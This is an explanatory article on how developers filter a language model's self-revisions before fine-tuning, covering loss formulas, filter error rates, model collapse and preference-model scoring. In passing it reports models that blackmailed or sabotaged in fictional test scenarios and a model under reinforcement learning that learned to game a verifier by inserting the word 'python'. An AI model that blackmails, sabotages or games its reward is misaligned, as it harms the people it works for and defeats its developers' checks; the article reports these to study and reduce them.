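# Filtering a model's self-revisions before fine-tuning: preference models, correctness checks and human spot checks

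## From first draft to training example

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers shape its answers by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples to make the model more likely to produce similar answers. Examples that people write are expensive. It is cheaper to have the model answer a prompt, criticise its answer and write a new version to use as training data. The first answer is the original response, and the new version is a self-revision, or revision. If the training works, the model then gives answers like the revised ones on its first attempt.

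Many revisions are no better than the originals, and some are worse, so developers often filter them before training. A filter is any rule that decides which revisions enter the training data, and the revisions that pass form the kept set. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from natural-language feedback, describes generate-then-filter as the central mechanism of self-improvement methods and the quality of the filter as a critical bottleneck.

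Self-rewriting is used in training commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set that Anthropic built from conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. In the last step, Anthropic's model Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and rewrote the response to fit it. In fictional scenarios that gave the model an opening for blackmail or sabotage, a model trained without this step misbehaved in 19% of trials, compared with about 1% for a model trained with it.

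### One prompt through the pipeline

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Anthropic paper on training with critiques and revisions, includes an example in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model, trained only to be helpful, recommends a made-up app. A fixed instruction then prompts the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its response. In its critique, the model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Another instruction prompts it to rewrite the response without the harmful content. In the revision, the model tells the user that this would be an invasion of privacy, advises against it and mentions the risk of legal trouble.

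Next, the filter checks the revision, perhaps alongside the original response, and accepts or rejects it. Any sensible filter would accept this one. The developer then pairs the user's question with the revision, as though the model had answered that way from the start, and leaves out the original response and the critique.

Revisions can be judged in several ways. A preference model is trained on many thousands of comparisons in which people, or another model, pick the better of two answers, and it learns to score answers in line with those choices. A verifier checks correctness against an external standard, such as a reference answer, a program's unit tests or a proof checker. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a verifier on mathematics and coding problems in *Self-Distillation Zero*. They sampled solutions, checked them, had the model revise, and kept about 6,000 examples in which the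 revision was correct. A model judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two, and it may be the same model that wrote the revision. In a spot check, people read a random sample of the filtered data and estimate its error rate. Human review is too slow to use on every revision, but developers use it to find out whether an automatic filter is reliable.

### The training loss

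Write x for a prompt, r for its revision and a for the filter's decision, with a = 1 for accept and a = 0 for reject. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the following sum small:

L(θ) = Σᵢ aᵢ · [ −log p(rᵢ | xᵢ; θ) ]

Here p is the probability that the model, given only the prompt, would write exactly the revision r. It is a product of one probability per token, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The negative logarithm is a penalty that is zero if the model is certain to write r and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training reduces the penalty by making each next token of the accepted revisions more likely. A rejected revision adds nothing to the total penalty, so training pushes the model neither toward it nor away from it.

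*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a more general form of accept-or-reject filtering, which weights each sample's log-probability by its reward if the reward is positive and by zero otherwise. Accept-or-reject filtering is the case where every positive reward equals one. STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, three earlier methods that fine-tune on a model's own filtered output, follow the same pattern. Leaving out the negative examples also keeps training stable, because with a negative weight on a bad answer, the optimiser could improve the objective indefinitely by making that answer less probable.

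The plain loss above, based on p(r | x), trains the model to produce only the finished answer r from the prompt x. He and colleagues added a term that trains it to produce the whole sequence from the prompt alone: the first attempt, a remark on whether to rephrase it or start over, and the revision. The model then often revised itself in the middle of an answer and wrote extremely long responses, so they had to train it further to shorten them.

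The loss also shows that a filter can only select among the texts the model has written, not improve them. Kutasov and colleagues tried selection without rewriting on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. They used a model judge to keep only the transcripts in which the model resisted, and training on these cut misbehaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%. Selecting by a preference model's score did even worse. The researchers attribute this to the preference model being poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in such a setting.

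### After a rejection

When the filter rejects a revision, the developer has to decide what to do with a prompt that has no training target. One option is to train on the original response. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built at Meta that does this. A Llama model comments on an existing answer, rewrites it, and then judges the new version against the old. If it prefers the new version, it repeats the process on that version, for up to ten rounds. If it prefers the old one, the process stops and the old answer is kept, so every prompt stays in the data.

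How much the model learns from such a fallback depends on where the original came from. If the model being trained wrote the originals, the only signal at the start of training is that these originals beat their revisions, because the gradients of this loss average to zero over a model's own unselected samples. This does not apply to originals from other sources, such as the public data sets from which Cayir and colleagues took many of theirs. Unrevised drafts can also help teach a model when to revise. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared examples in which a critique ends with a decision to keep or revise the draft, then removed some of the "keep" examples so that they made up a third of the data.

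Dropping the prompt is simpler and happens by default, but the dropped prompts are disproportionately the ones that are hard for the model. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam, reports this effect with ordinary samples rather than revisions. For 31,470 questions, none of four sampled solutions reached the known answer, so those questions contributed nothing to supervised fine-tuning, though the developers later used them in reinforcement learning. Losing coverage also makes experiments harder to interpret. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a correctness filter on generated programs kept 276 of 410 on one coding benchmark but only 689 of 2,500 on another. The researchers did not replace the discarded programs, so the filtered and unfiltered runs differed in task coverage and number of training updates as well as correctness.

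The developer can also sample another revision and try again. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, did this with feedback: when the model, acting as verifier, called a solution incorrect, that verdict went into the prompt for the next attempt. It was among their better methods, and they note its high computational cost. (Choosing the best of several revisions is a close relative.)

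A made-up example shows how much the choice changes the data. Revisions pass the filter 90% of the time on 1,000 easy prompts and 10% of the time on 1,000 hard ones.

| After a rejection | Easy prompts in the data | Hard prompts in the data | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the original | 1,000 (900 with revisions) | 1,000 (100 with revisions) | 50% |
| Drop the prompt | 900 | 100 | 10% |
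| Try up to four revisions | 1,000 | 344 | 26% |

The last row assumes that each attempt is independent of the one before, which is too optimistic. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,340 college-level materials science questions, tested self-correction on five models. When an answer was wrong both before and after revision, it was the same wrong answer 56.1% of the time. Each retry on a hard prompt is also another chance for the filter to accept a bad revision, so accepted revisions are likely to be least reliable for the prompts that retrying recovers.

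### An unfiltered baseline

The supervised stage of Constitutional AI, the source of the wifi example, had no filter, so a = 1 for every revision in the notation above. Bai and colleagues started from 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers ("red-team" prompts), of which people had written 42,496 and a model had generated 140,335. For each prompt, the helpful-only model went through four rounds of critique and revision, which produced about 731,000 revisions in total. Each round used one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and started from the previous round's revision. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pre-trained model, one without any assistant training, on the revisions from every round. They mixed in unrevised answers to 135,296 harmless prompts so that the model would stay helpful. Tayal and colleagues list adherence to the principles as this method's filter, but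 that describes the supervised stage only loosely, because the principles guided the rewriting and no revisions were discarded. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), a replication on the small open model Llama 3-8B, pairs each question with its final revision and also describes no filter.

Constitutional AI used preference models at this stage only to measure the revisions. Bai and colleagues scored the original responses and each round of revisions with large preference models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every round, as did scores from a preference model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons, but scores for helpfulness alone fell. Some of that drop is desirable, since a model that scores only helpfulness will mark down a refusal to break into someone's wifi. But it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the drop reflects a real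 loss of useful content.

The rise in scores also calls for some caution. Bai and colleagues warn that preference-model scores become less calibrated at higher values, so a gap between two high scores is a poorer guide to how often people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Consistent with this, they found when reading samples that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later revisions was less obvious even though the scores kept rising.

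Training on everything worked reasonably well. The resulting model was only meant as a starting point for a reinforcement-learning stage. In comparisons, crowdworkers found it more harmless but less helpful than the helpful-only model, and both less harmless and less helpful than a model trained with reinforcement learning on human judgements of helpfulness and harm.

### Why filter at all

Constitutional AI had an advantage that most uses of self-revision lack. Its prompts were there to draw bad answers out of a model with no training in harmlessness, so a revision had little to spoil. Where the originals are often good, the sums come out differently. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, works with two rates: the recovery rate R, the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate H, the share of right answers that it breaks. If A is the accuracy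 of the original responses, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) · R − A · H

Zhang had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without outside information, and accepted every revision. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), in 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations).

Revision can raise a model's accuracy considerably and still spoil correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 25.5 percentage points on GSM8K, fixing 381 wrong answers, but it also broke 44 of the 230 it had got right, a harm rate of 19.1%. Its accuracy rose overall because it started at only 17.4%. With the same repair and harm rates and a starting accuracy of 80%, revision would have lowered accuracy by about 8 points. As training data, its unfiltered revisions would have been 57% wrong. A perfect verifier would have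 kept the 567 correct revisions, and falling back on the originals would have recovered the 44 answers that revision broke. Neither version was right for the other 708 questions.

Many of the errors that self-revision introduces start in the critique. In MatSciBench's test, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better, and 69.6% of the changes from right to wrong came from the model finding fault with a correct answer. Bai and colleagues also found that their largest model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals, and for large models skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. These results are more reassuring for harmlessness, where the rewriting instruction already specifies what to remove, than for errors the model first has to find.

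In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models' ability to find faults in their answers separately from their ability to fix them. They gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems, each with a checklist of what a good answer must contain, and let them revise over five turns. Without feedback, the models of that year barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which checklist items they had missed, the stronger models fixed nearly everything, with Claude Opus 4.1 reaching 98.4%. A self-revision pipeline has no such feedback, so a mistaken critique carries over into the revision, and the filter is the last chance to catch it before training.

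## How the filter's accuracy limits the gain

A filter can err by rejecting a good revision, meaning one that is better than the original response, or by accepting a bad one. The true-positive rate, t, is the share of good revisions that the filter keeps, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of bad revisions that it keeps. The share of revisions that are good before filtering is g.

Out of N revisions, the filter keeps N·g·t good ones and N·(1 − g)·f bad ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a kept revision is good:

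odds after filtering = g / (1 − g) × t / f

The first factor is the odds before filtering, so the filter's whole contribution to precision is the ratio t / f.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 revisions, of which 60% are better than the original and 40% are worse. A filter that keeps 90% of the better revisions (t = 0.9) and 30% of the worse ones (f = 0.3) would keep 5,400 better revisions and 1,200 worse ones, or 6,600 in all. The odds that a revision is better rise from 1.5 before filtering to 4.5 after, which means the filter's precision is 81.8%. A filter with t = 0.09 and f = 0.03 would have the same precision but keep only 660 revisions.

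To take the amount of data into account, suppose that the developer trains on the original response wherever the filter rejects the revision. Suppose also that a good revision is one unit better than its original and a bad one is one unit worse. The training answers then improve, on average per prompt, by

net gain = g·t − (1 − g)·f = 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42

Accepting every revision would give a net gain of 0.20, and a perfect filter would give 0.60. This filter loses 0.18 of that, 0.06 by rejecting good revisions and 0.12 by accepting bad ones. These figures assume that a bad revision does as much harm as a good one does good. If it did three times as much harm, this filter's net gain would fall to 0.18, and accepting everything would give a loss of 0.60.

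The same filter gives very different results when the revisions are better or worse to begin with:

| Good revisions before filtering | Precision of the kept set | Net gain, no filter | Net gain, this filter | Net gain, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.4% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 81.8% | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 56.3% | −0.40 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 42.9% | −0.60 | −0.06 | 0.20 |

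When 90% of the revisions are good, the filter does slightly more harm than good because it discards 900 good revisions to remove 700 bad ones. When only 20% are good, most of the revisions it keeps are bad, and the developer would do better to train on the originals. Making the filter stricter or looser changes both the share of good revisions it discards and the share of bad ones it removes, as a later section discusses.

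### When most of the kept set is wrong

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to a model trained on data like this, and whether a filter prevents model collapse, the decline that can set in when models train on the output of other models.

In their theoretical set-up, each example is a point that belongs to one of two overlapping groups. An AI model labels the points and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A filter then keeps correct labels at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and a simple linear classifier learns from what is left. With unlimited data, the classifier's accuracy depends on which side of a breakdown point p lies:

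p* = 1 / (1 + f / t)

The classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on every point if p is below p*, and disagrees on every point if p is above p*.

The breakdown point is where the kept set goes from mostly correct labels to mostly wrong ones. The ratio of correct to wrong labels in the kept set is (1 − p)·t to p·f, so wrong labels are the majority when p exceeds t / (t + f), which equals p*. A classifier with unlimited data learns the majority label, and because there are only two labels, it learns the opposite of the truth when most of them are wrong.

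The breakdown point p* is 0.5 with no filter and 1 with a perfect filter. In the worked example it is 1 / (1 + 0.3/0.9) = 0.75, well above the 40% of revisions that are bad. The last row of the table, with 80% bad revisions, is past the breakdown point. The net gain also turns negative at p*, because gains and losses of equal size cancel when exactly half of the kept set is bad.

The theorem relies on strong idealisations, including that the filter's decision on each example is independent of its decisions on the others. With infinite data, a filter with 51% precision is as good as one with 99%, but this is not true of any real data set. In Feng and colleagues' simulations with finite data, a weak filter gave its best results with about 10,000 examples, and adding more examples from that filter made the classifier worse.

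Binary labels are perhaps the least realistic assumption for language models, whose answers can be wrong in many ways. Feng and colleagues relaxed this assumption by training a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, to predict the five eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Ordinary software can compute these numbers, so every prediction is easy to check. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 1%, and the model's default answer was correct for 20.2% of matrices. The model could often produce a correct answer but could not pick it out. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, the best candidate was correct 60.4% of the time, but the one to which it gave the highest probability was correct only 19.2% of the time.

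Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the default answers, using artificial filters that kept every correct answer and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones. Without a filter, even a model trained on 10 million examples was worse than the one that produced them. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new models began to outperform the old one at a p* of about 0.65, which the researchers consider close to the old model's error rate of about 80%.

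The difference between those two numbers is still informative. By the odds formula, only about a third of the kept answers were correct at that point, yet training on them did not make the model worse. One likely reason is that many of the wrong answers were nearly right, since two-thirds of the old model's answers were within 2%. For essays or programs too, the breakdown point is better read as a warning sign than as a sharp limit.

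*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later theoretical study of linear regression, supports a more gradual picture. Its filter accepts a data point that lies close enough to the filter's own, possibly biased, prediction. After one round of training, part of the model's error is random and shrinks as the filter accepts more data. The rest depends on the filter's bias and the starting model's quality, and more data does not remove it. Performance therefore changes smoothly with the filter's bias, its strictness and the amount of data. With further rounds, the model converges on the filter's own estimate, so early gains level off or reverse unless the filter is unbiased. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) adds, also for linear regression, that a filter changes the mix of inputs as well as the quality and number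 of accepted answers. In a revision pipeline, dropping hard prompts also changes the mix of inputs.

Feng and colleagues also tested filters on news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a data set of 307,000 articles and had it summarise all of them. They then kept the summaries that were most predictable to either Llama-2 itself or a Llama-3 model. Although Llama-3 wrote better summaries by their measure, its selection was about as useful as a random one. Training on Llama-2's own selection produced a better model than the one that had written the summaries. The measured p* was also higher for Llama-2.

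So a model that writes better summaries does not necessarily filter them better. But Feng and colleagues attribute the result to Llama-2 selecting summaries that were easy for it to learn from, and they point out that the extra articles added new information. Predictability is also a crude measure of quality, and Llama-3 might have done better if they had prompted it to judge the summaries.

### The generation-verification gap

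The eigenvalue model had good answers among its candidates but could not find them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a measure of how well a model can do this, which they call the generation-verification gap. It is the average quality of a model's outputs after filtering, minus their average quality before. If every output is simply good or bad, that is precision minus g, and a little algebra gives

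gap = g·(1 − g)·(t − f) / k

where k is the share of outputs that the filter keeps. In the worked example the gap is 0.818 − 0.6 = 0.218. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room left for improvement. If all the prompts in the example were alike, it would be 0.218 / 0.4, or about 0.55.

The gap describes the data, and the trained model may improve by less. Song and colleagues show that the model improves by at least the gap minus an error term for imperfect imitation of the filtered data. In their experiments, some models appeared to improve by more than the gap because fine-tuning taught them the answer format that the benchmark required, without improving their answers.

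To measure the gap, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from base models of several families and had each model judge its own answers. The answers were fresh attempts, but the same arithmetic applies to revisions. On mathematics, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models with nearly every judging method, even though those models solved some of the problems. On trivia questions, it was below one percentage point at every model size, including a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

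Only the largest models gained from checking their own 4×4 Sudoku grids, even though checking a finished grid is in principle much easier than solving one. For Qwen-2-72B, filtering raised accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%. Filtering by self-checking therefore helps only when the task is easier to check than to do and the model is capable of checking it.

With a suitable method of judging, such as reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. The gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model writing the answers, because a bigger model's mistakes were harder to detect. This fits intuition better than the Llama-3 result. The judges here were assessing answers, mostly within one model family.

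Later work has found similar effects of size. Qi and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In their method, a model retried when it judged its attempt incorrect. If it then judged the revision correct, the two became a training pair, and training made the revision more likely relative to the rejected attempt. They compared this with training on ordinary samples labelled using the true solutions.

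| Model | Accuracy before training | Trained on self-judged revisions | Trained with true solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained nothing from its own judgement, while the largest gained almost as much as it did with true solutions. The 4B model gained much less on open-ended reasoning problems, at most about three points.

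Qi and colleagues also measured the 4B model's error rates as a judge, on a balanced sample of 100 solutions. It accepted 26 of 50 correct solutions and 21 of 50 incorrect ones. With t = 0.52 and f = 0.42, the odds improve by a factor of only 1.24. The model solved about 62% of the small puzzles used for training, so this filter would raise precision to only about 67%. Yet training on plain accept-or-reject verdicts, without revision, raised the model's average accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%. The error rates are rough because the sample is small, and the model also learned from the rejected solutions, so plain filtered fine-tuning might have raised accuracy less.

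Writing tasks have no reference answer, so *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used comparisons between pairs of answers as the training signal. The trained models beat their untrained versions 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. But a model that is larger or more skilled at a task is not necessarily good at checking answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better solutions did not alone make it better at verifying them, but training it only to verify did improve its solutions.

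The result for trivia needs the most qualification. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) taught models invented facts and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, and the gap closed as they saw the fact more often. Real facts with different amounts of coverage showed the same pattern. GPT 5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, but when shown scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones.

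These findings do not necessarily contradict Song and colleagues. A self-revision filter has to evaluate the model's own guesses, and a wrong guess may be harder to reject than an altered score.

### The same rates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a model writes several answers to each problem and the verifier marks each one right or wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, makes answers with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely. The model then writes new answers, and the process repeats. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, January 2026) examines how this training behaves when the verifier makes mistakes.

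A good answer earns a mark with probability t and a bad one with probability f, so the average advantage of a good answer is proportional to J = t − f. If p is the model's probability of giving a bad answer, it changes over time in the simplest case as

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Bad answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At exactly zero there is no systematic learning. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition.

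They tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B, which solved 12.8% of a set of Python problems beforehand, with unit-test results that they had deliberately corrupted.

| J | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

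At the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The equation suggests that this is because, when most answers are wrong, a verifier that never rewards a wrong answer rewards few answers, so σ is small and learning is faster. At the model's starting accuracy, the equation predicts that learning starts more than twice as fast with the verifier that has no false positives as with the other verifier with J = 0.3.

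The theory also predicts that, as long as J is positive, noise slows learning without changing its end point. The experiments are weaker evidence for this because they stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. But if training includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, as it often does, the theory predicts that the end point depends on J.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the natural flaws of weak test suites rather than artificial noise and found, as the theory predicts, that wrongly accepted programs did not become more common during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark even with the marks reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed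 at 30%, where J was still 0.4. The theory also assumes that errors are random. In another study, a verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the model learned to use the word.

Some of this carries over to filtered fine-tuning. The gap formula contains the same t − f, so the kept set is better than the unfiltered revisions exactly when J is positive, but it may still be worse than the originals. A filter that accepts half of the revisions at random has J = 0, and in Rad and colleagues' setting the model would learn nothing. In the worked example, the same filter would still give a net gain of 0.10, because the revisions are better than the originals on average. In the last row of the first table, a filter with J = 0.6 makes the data worse. Whether the kept set is better to train on than the originals depends on the breakdown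 point, which in turn depends on how many revisions were bad before filtering.

"Rate, not fate" does not carry over to a single round, where the filter's errors limit the final quality of the data as well as the speed of progress. Reinforcement learning applies the filter again after every small improvement, so a slight advantage for good answers accumulates. One round of filtering multiplies the odds by t / f only once. If the model imitated the kept set perfectly and the filter's rates never changed, three rounds would raise the odds in the example from 1.5 to 4.5, then 13.5, then 40.5. But the filter's rates do change, and Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of a model judging itself.

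One advantage of a single round is that the model writes all its revisions before training starts, so it cannot gradually learn to produce whatever fools the filter, as the model in the "python" experiment did. The filter's mistakes still end up in the training data, but training is less likely to multiply them.

### Errors that the reviser and the filter share

The rates t and f are averages over all revisions, so they can hide a serious problem. Suppose the model in the worked example has a misconception about one topic, which accounts for 1,500 of the 10,000 prompts and 1,000 of the 4,000 bad revisions. The other 3,000 bad revisions are unrelated mistakes spread over the remaining 8,500 prompts.

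One filter makes errors independently of the reviser and accepts 30% of bad revisions, whether they come from the reviser's misconception or from slips. Another filter shares the misconception, so it accepts 90% of bad revisions on that topic but only 10% of slips. Both filters accept 90% of good revisions on every topic.

| | Independent filter: good / bad kept | Precision | Filter with the same misconception: good / bad kept | Precision |
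|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one topic | 450 / 300 | 60% | 450 / 900 | 33% |
| Everything else | 4,950 / 900 | 85% | 4,950 / 300 | 94% |
| Total | 5,400 / 1,200 | 82% | 5,400 / 1,200 | 82% |

Both filters have t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 overall and keep the same number of bad revisions. But the second filter is past its breakdown point on the topic of the misconception. It accepts good and bad revisions equally often there, so p* is 0.5, and two-thirds of the revisions on that topic are bad. Training on the revisions it keeps would strengthen the misconception, even though the data as a whole looked as clean as the first filter's.

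Shared errors are also more likely to be alike, so they tend to push the model in the same direction instead of partly cancelling out as random errors do.

Training on majority votes, in which the model answers a question many times and its most common answer is treated as correct, shows both effects. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the marks based on them were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so few matched the wrong majority and most were correctly marked as wrong. This protection disappears if the wrong answers converge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), such training at first kept pace with training on true answers. On the study's largest set of problems, test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while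 the model's agreement with itself rose sharply. By the end it was giving nearly the same final answer whatever the question. A single round of filtering is unlikely to cause such a collapse, which took many rounds of reinforcement learning, but the weakness in the judge is present from the start.

Knowing the average error rates and correcting for them is not enough either. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that adjusts training for a known rate of verifier error. It helped when errors depended only on whether an answer was right or wrong, but it failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied.

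The false-positive rate also depends on which model made the mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, accepted 32% of a weak model's incorrect answers but 83% of a stronger model's. If t is 0.9, that increase would cut t / f from 2.8 to 1.1, and the filter would barely improve the odds. Developers therefore need to estimate the rates on revisions from the model they are about to train.

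## Scoring revisions with preference models

Developers often use a preference model to filter revisions of summaries, advice and other writing, because these have no reference answers or unit tests. The preference model's true-positive and false-positive rates depend on the comparisons it was trained on and on how much the revision differs from the original.

### From comparisons to a score

A preference model usually starts out as a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, the score s(x, y) of an answer y to a prompt x. They then fit the scores to comparisons between answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

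P(A preferred to B) = σ( s(x, A) − s(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The training loss for each pair is −log σ(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer scores much higher. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

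To filter a revision, the developer runs the preference model on the prompt with the revision, and usually again on the prompt with the original response. If the original scores 1.2 and the revision 1.9, the gap of 0.7 means the model predicts that people would prefer the revision 67% of the time.

The formula uses only the difference in score between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would not change any of the predicted probabilities, so training does not determine what a score of 1.9 means on its own. This is one reason to be careful with fixed score thresholds.

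Preference models also rarely give two answers the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) notes that the top models agree with annotators on 94% of RewardBench, a standard test for preference models, and on 84% of its harder successor, yet score equally good answers differently. A filter that accepts every revision with a higher score than its original will therefore accept, more or less at random, many revisions that changed nothing important.

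### Choosing among five refinements

An early method, Imitation Learning from Language Feedback, used a score to choose among several revisions. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. An early instruction-trained version of GPT-3 wrote a summary, and an annotator described the summary's most important shortcoming. The model then wrote five revisions based on this feedback.

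The same model scored each refinement by answering a prompt that asked whether the refinement incorporated the feedback. The score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Scheurer and colleagues worded the question in five ways, averaged the results and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the top-scoring refinement for each post. This procedure always keeps one refinement per post, even if all five refinements are worse than the original.

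To test the scorer, people compared its choice with a randomly chosen refinement. Other methods tried were simpler rules and preference models trained on 5,000 human comparisons of summaries.

| How the refinement was chosen | Win rate against a random choice | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Longest refinement | 65.0% | 2.7 |
| Preference model based on OPT-13B | 63.3% | 2.7 |
| Preference model based on GPT-3 | 61.8% | 2.9 |
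| Best single prompt | 58.0% | 2.9 |
| Average of five prompts | 56.0% | 3.0 |
| Worst single prompt | 50.0% | 3.0 |
| Similarity to the text of the feedback | 48.3% | 3.0 |

If the random choice comes from the same five refinements, even a perfect scorer would win only about 90% of the time, because the random choice would match the scorer's one time in five and a tie counts as half a win.

According to the paper's caption, the average of five prompts performed best, but two other methods scored higher. Picking the longest refinement scored 9 points higher, a little over two standard errors if the two estimates are independent. One of the single prompts scored 2 points higher, which could easily be chance. Scheurer and colleagues still have a sensible argument for averaging instead of using a single prompt. Averaging makes the result depend less on the wording, and one of their five wordings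 was no better than a random choice.

Length was probably such a good guide because the model's original summaries tended to leave content out. About 77% of the feedback concerned missing content, and the summaries that annotators wrote averaged 41 tokens, compared with 29 for the model's originals, so a longer refinement was more likely to have added what was missing. Favoring longer refinements would work poorly on tasks where answers tend to be too long.

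A weak scorer can beat random choice and still be less useful than counting words, so developers should compare a scorer with a trivial rule before relying on it. The trained preference models did not beat the length rule either, and they may have been rewarding length themselves, a bias discussed in a later section.

Selecting refinements by score improved the data. In a separate human evaluation, refinements written without feedback beat the original summaries 59.4% of the time. With human feedback, a randomly chosen refinement beat the original 63.9% of the time, and the top-scoring one did so 69.1% of the time. Selection therefore added 5.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 4.5 added by the feedback.

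A model fine-tuned on 5,000 chosen refinements wrote summaries that beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model fine-tuned on the original summaries. The comparison included no model trained on randomly chosen refinements, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from selecting refinements and how much came from refining.

### Scores before and after revision

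Preference models can also show which answers are worth revising. In *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to revise answers. They used data from Nectar, a collection of 183,000 dialogues in which GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt. The reviser learned to turn a lower-ranked answer into the top-ranked one.

After revision, preference-model scores generally rose for poor answers but fell for some good ones. The reviser rewrote good and poor answers alike, which is not surprising because its training data contained no examples of answers that should be left unchanged.

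Chen and colleagues then used the difference between the two scores to teach the reviser when to hold back. They ran it on new prompts and labelled each case by how much the score rose:

- Above 1.0, the label was "major revision".
- Between 0.3 and 1.0, it was usually "minor revision".
- Below 0.3, it was usually "no revision".

If these are Bradley-Terry scores, a value of 0.3 corresponds to a 57% chance that the revision is better, and a value of 1.0 to a 73% chance. Further training taught the reviser to predict the label before writing anything.

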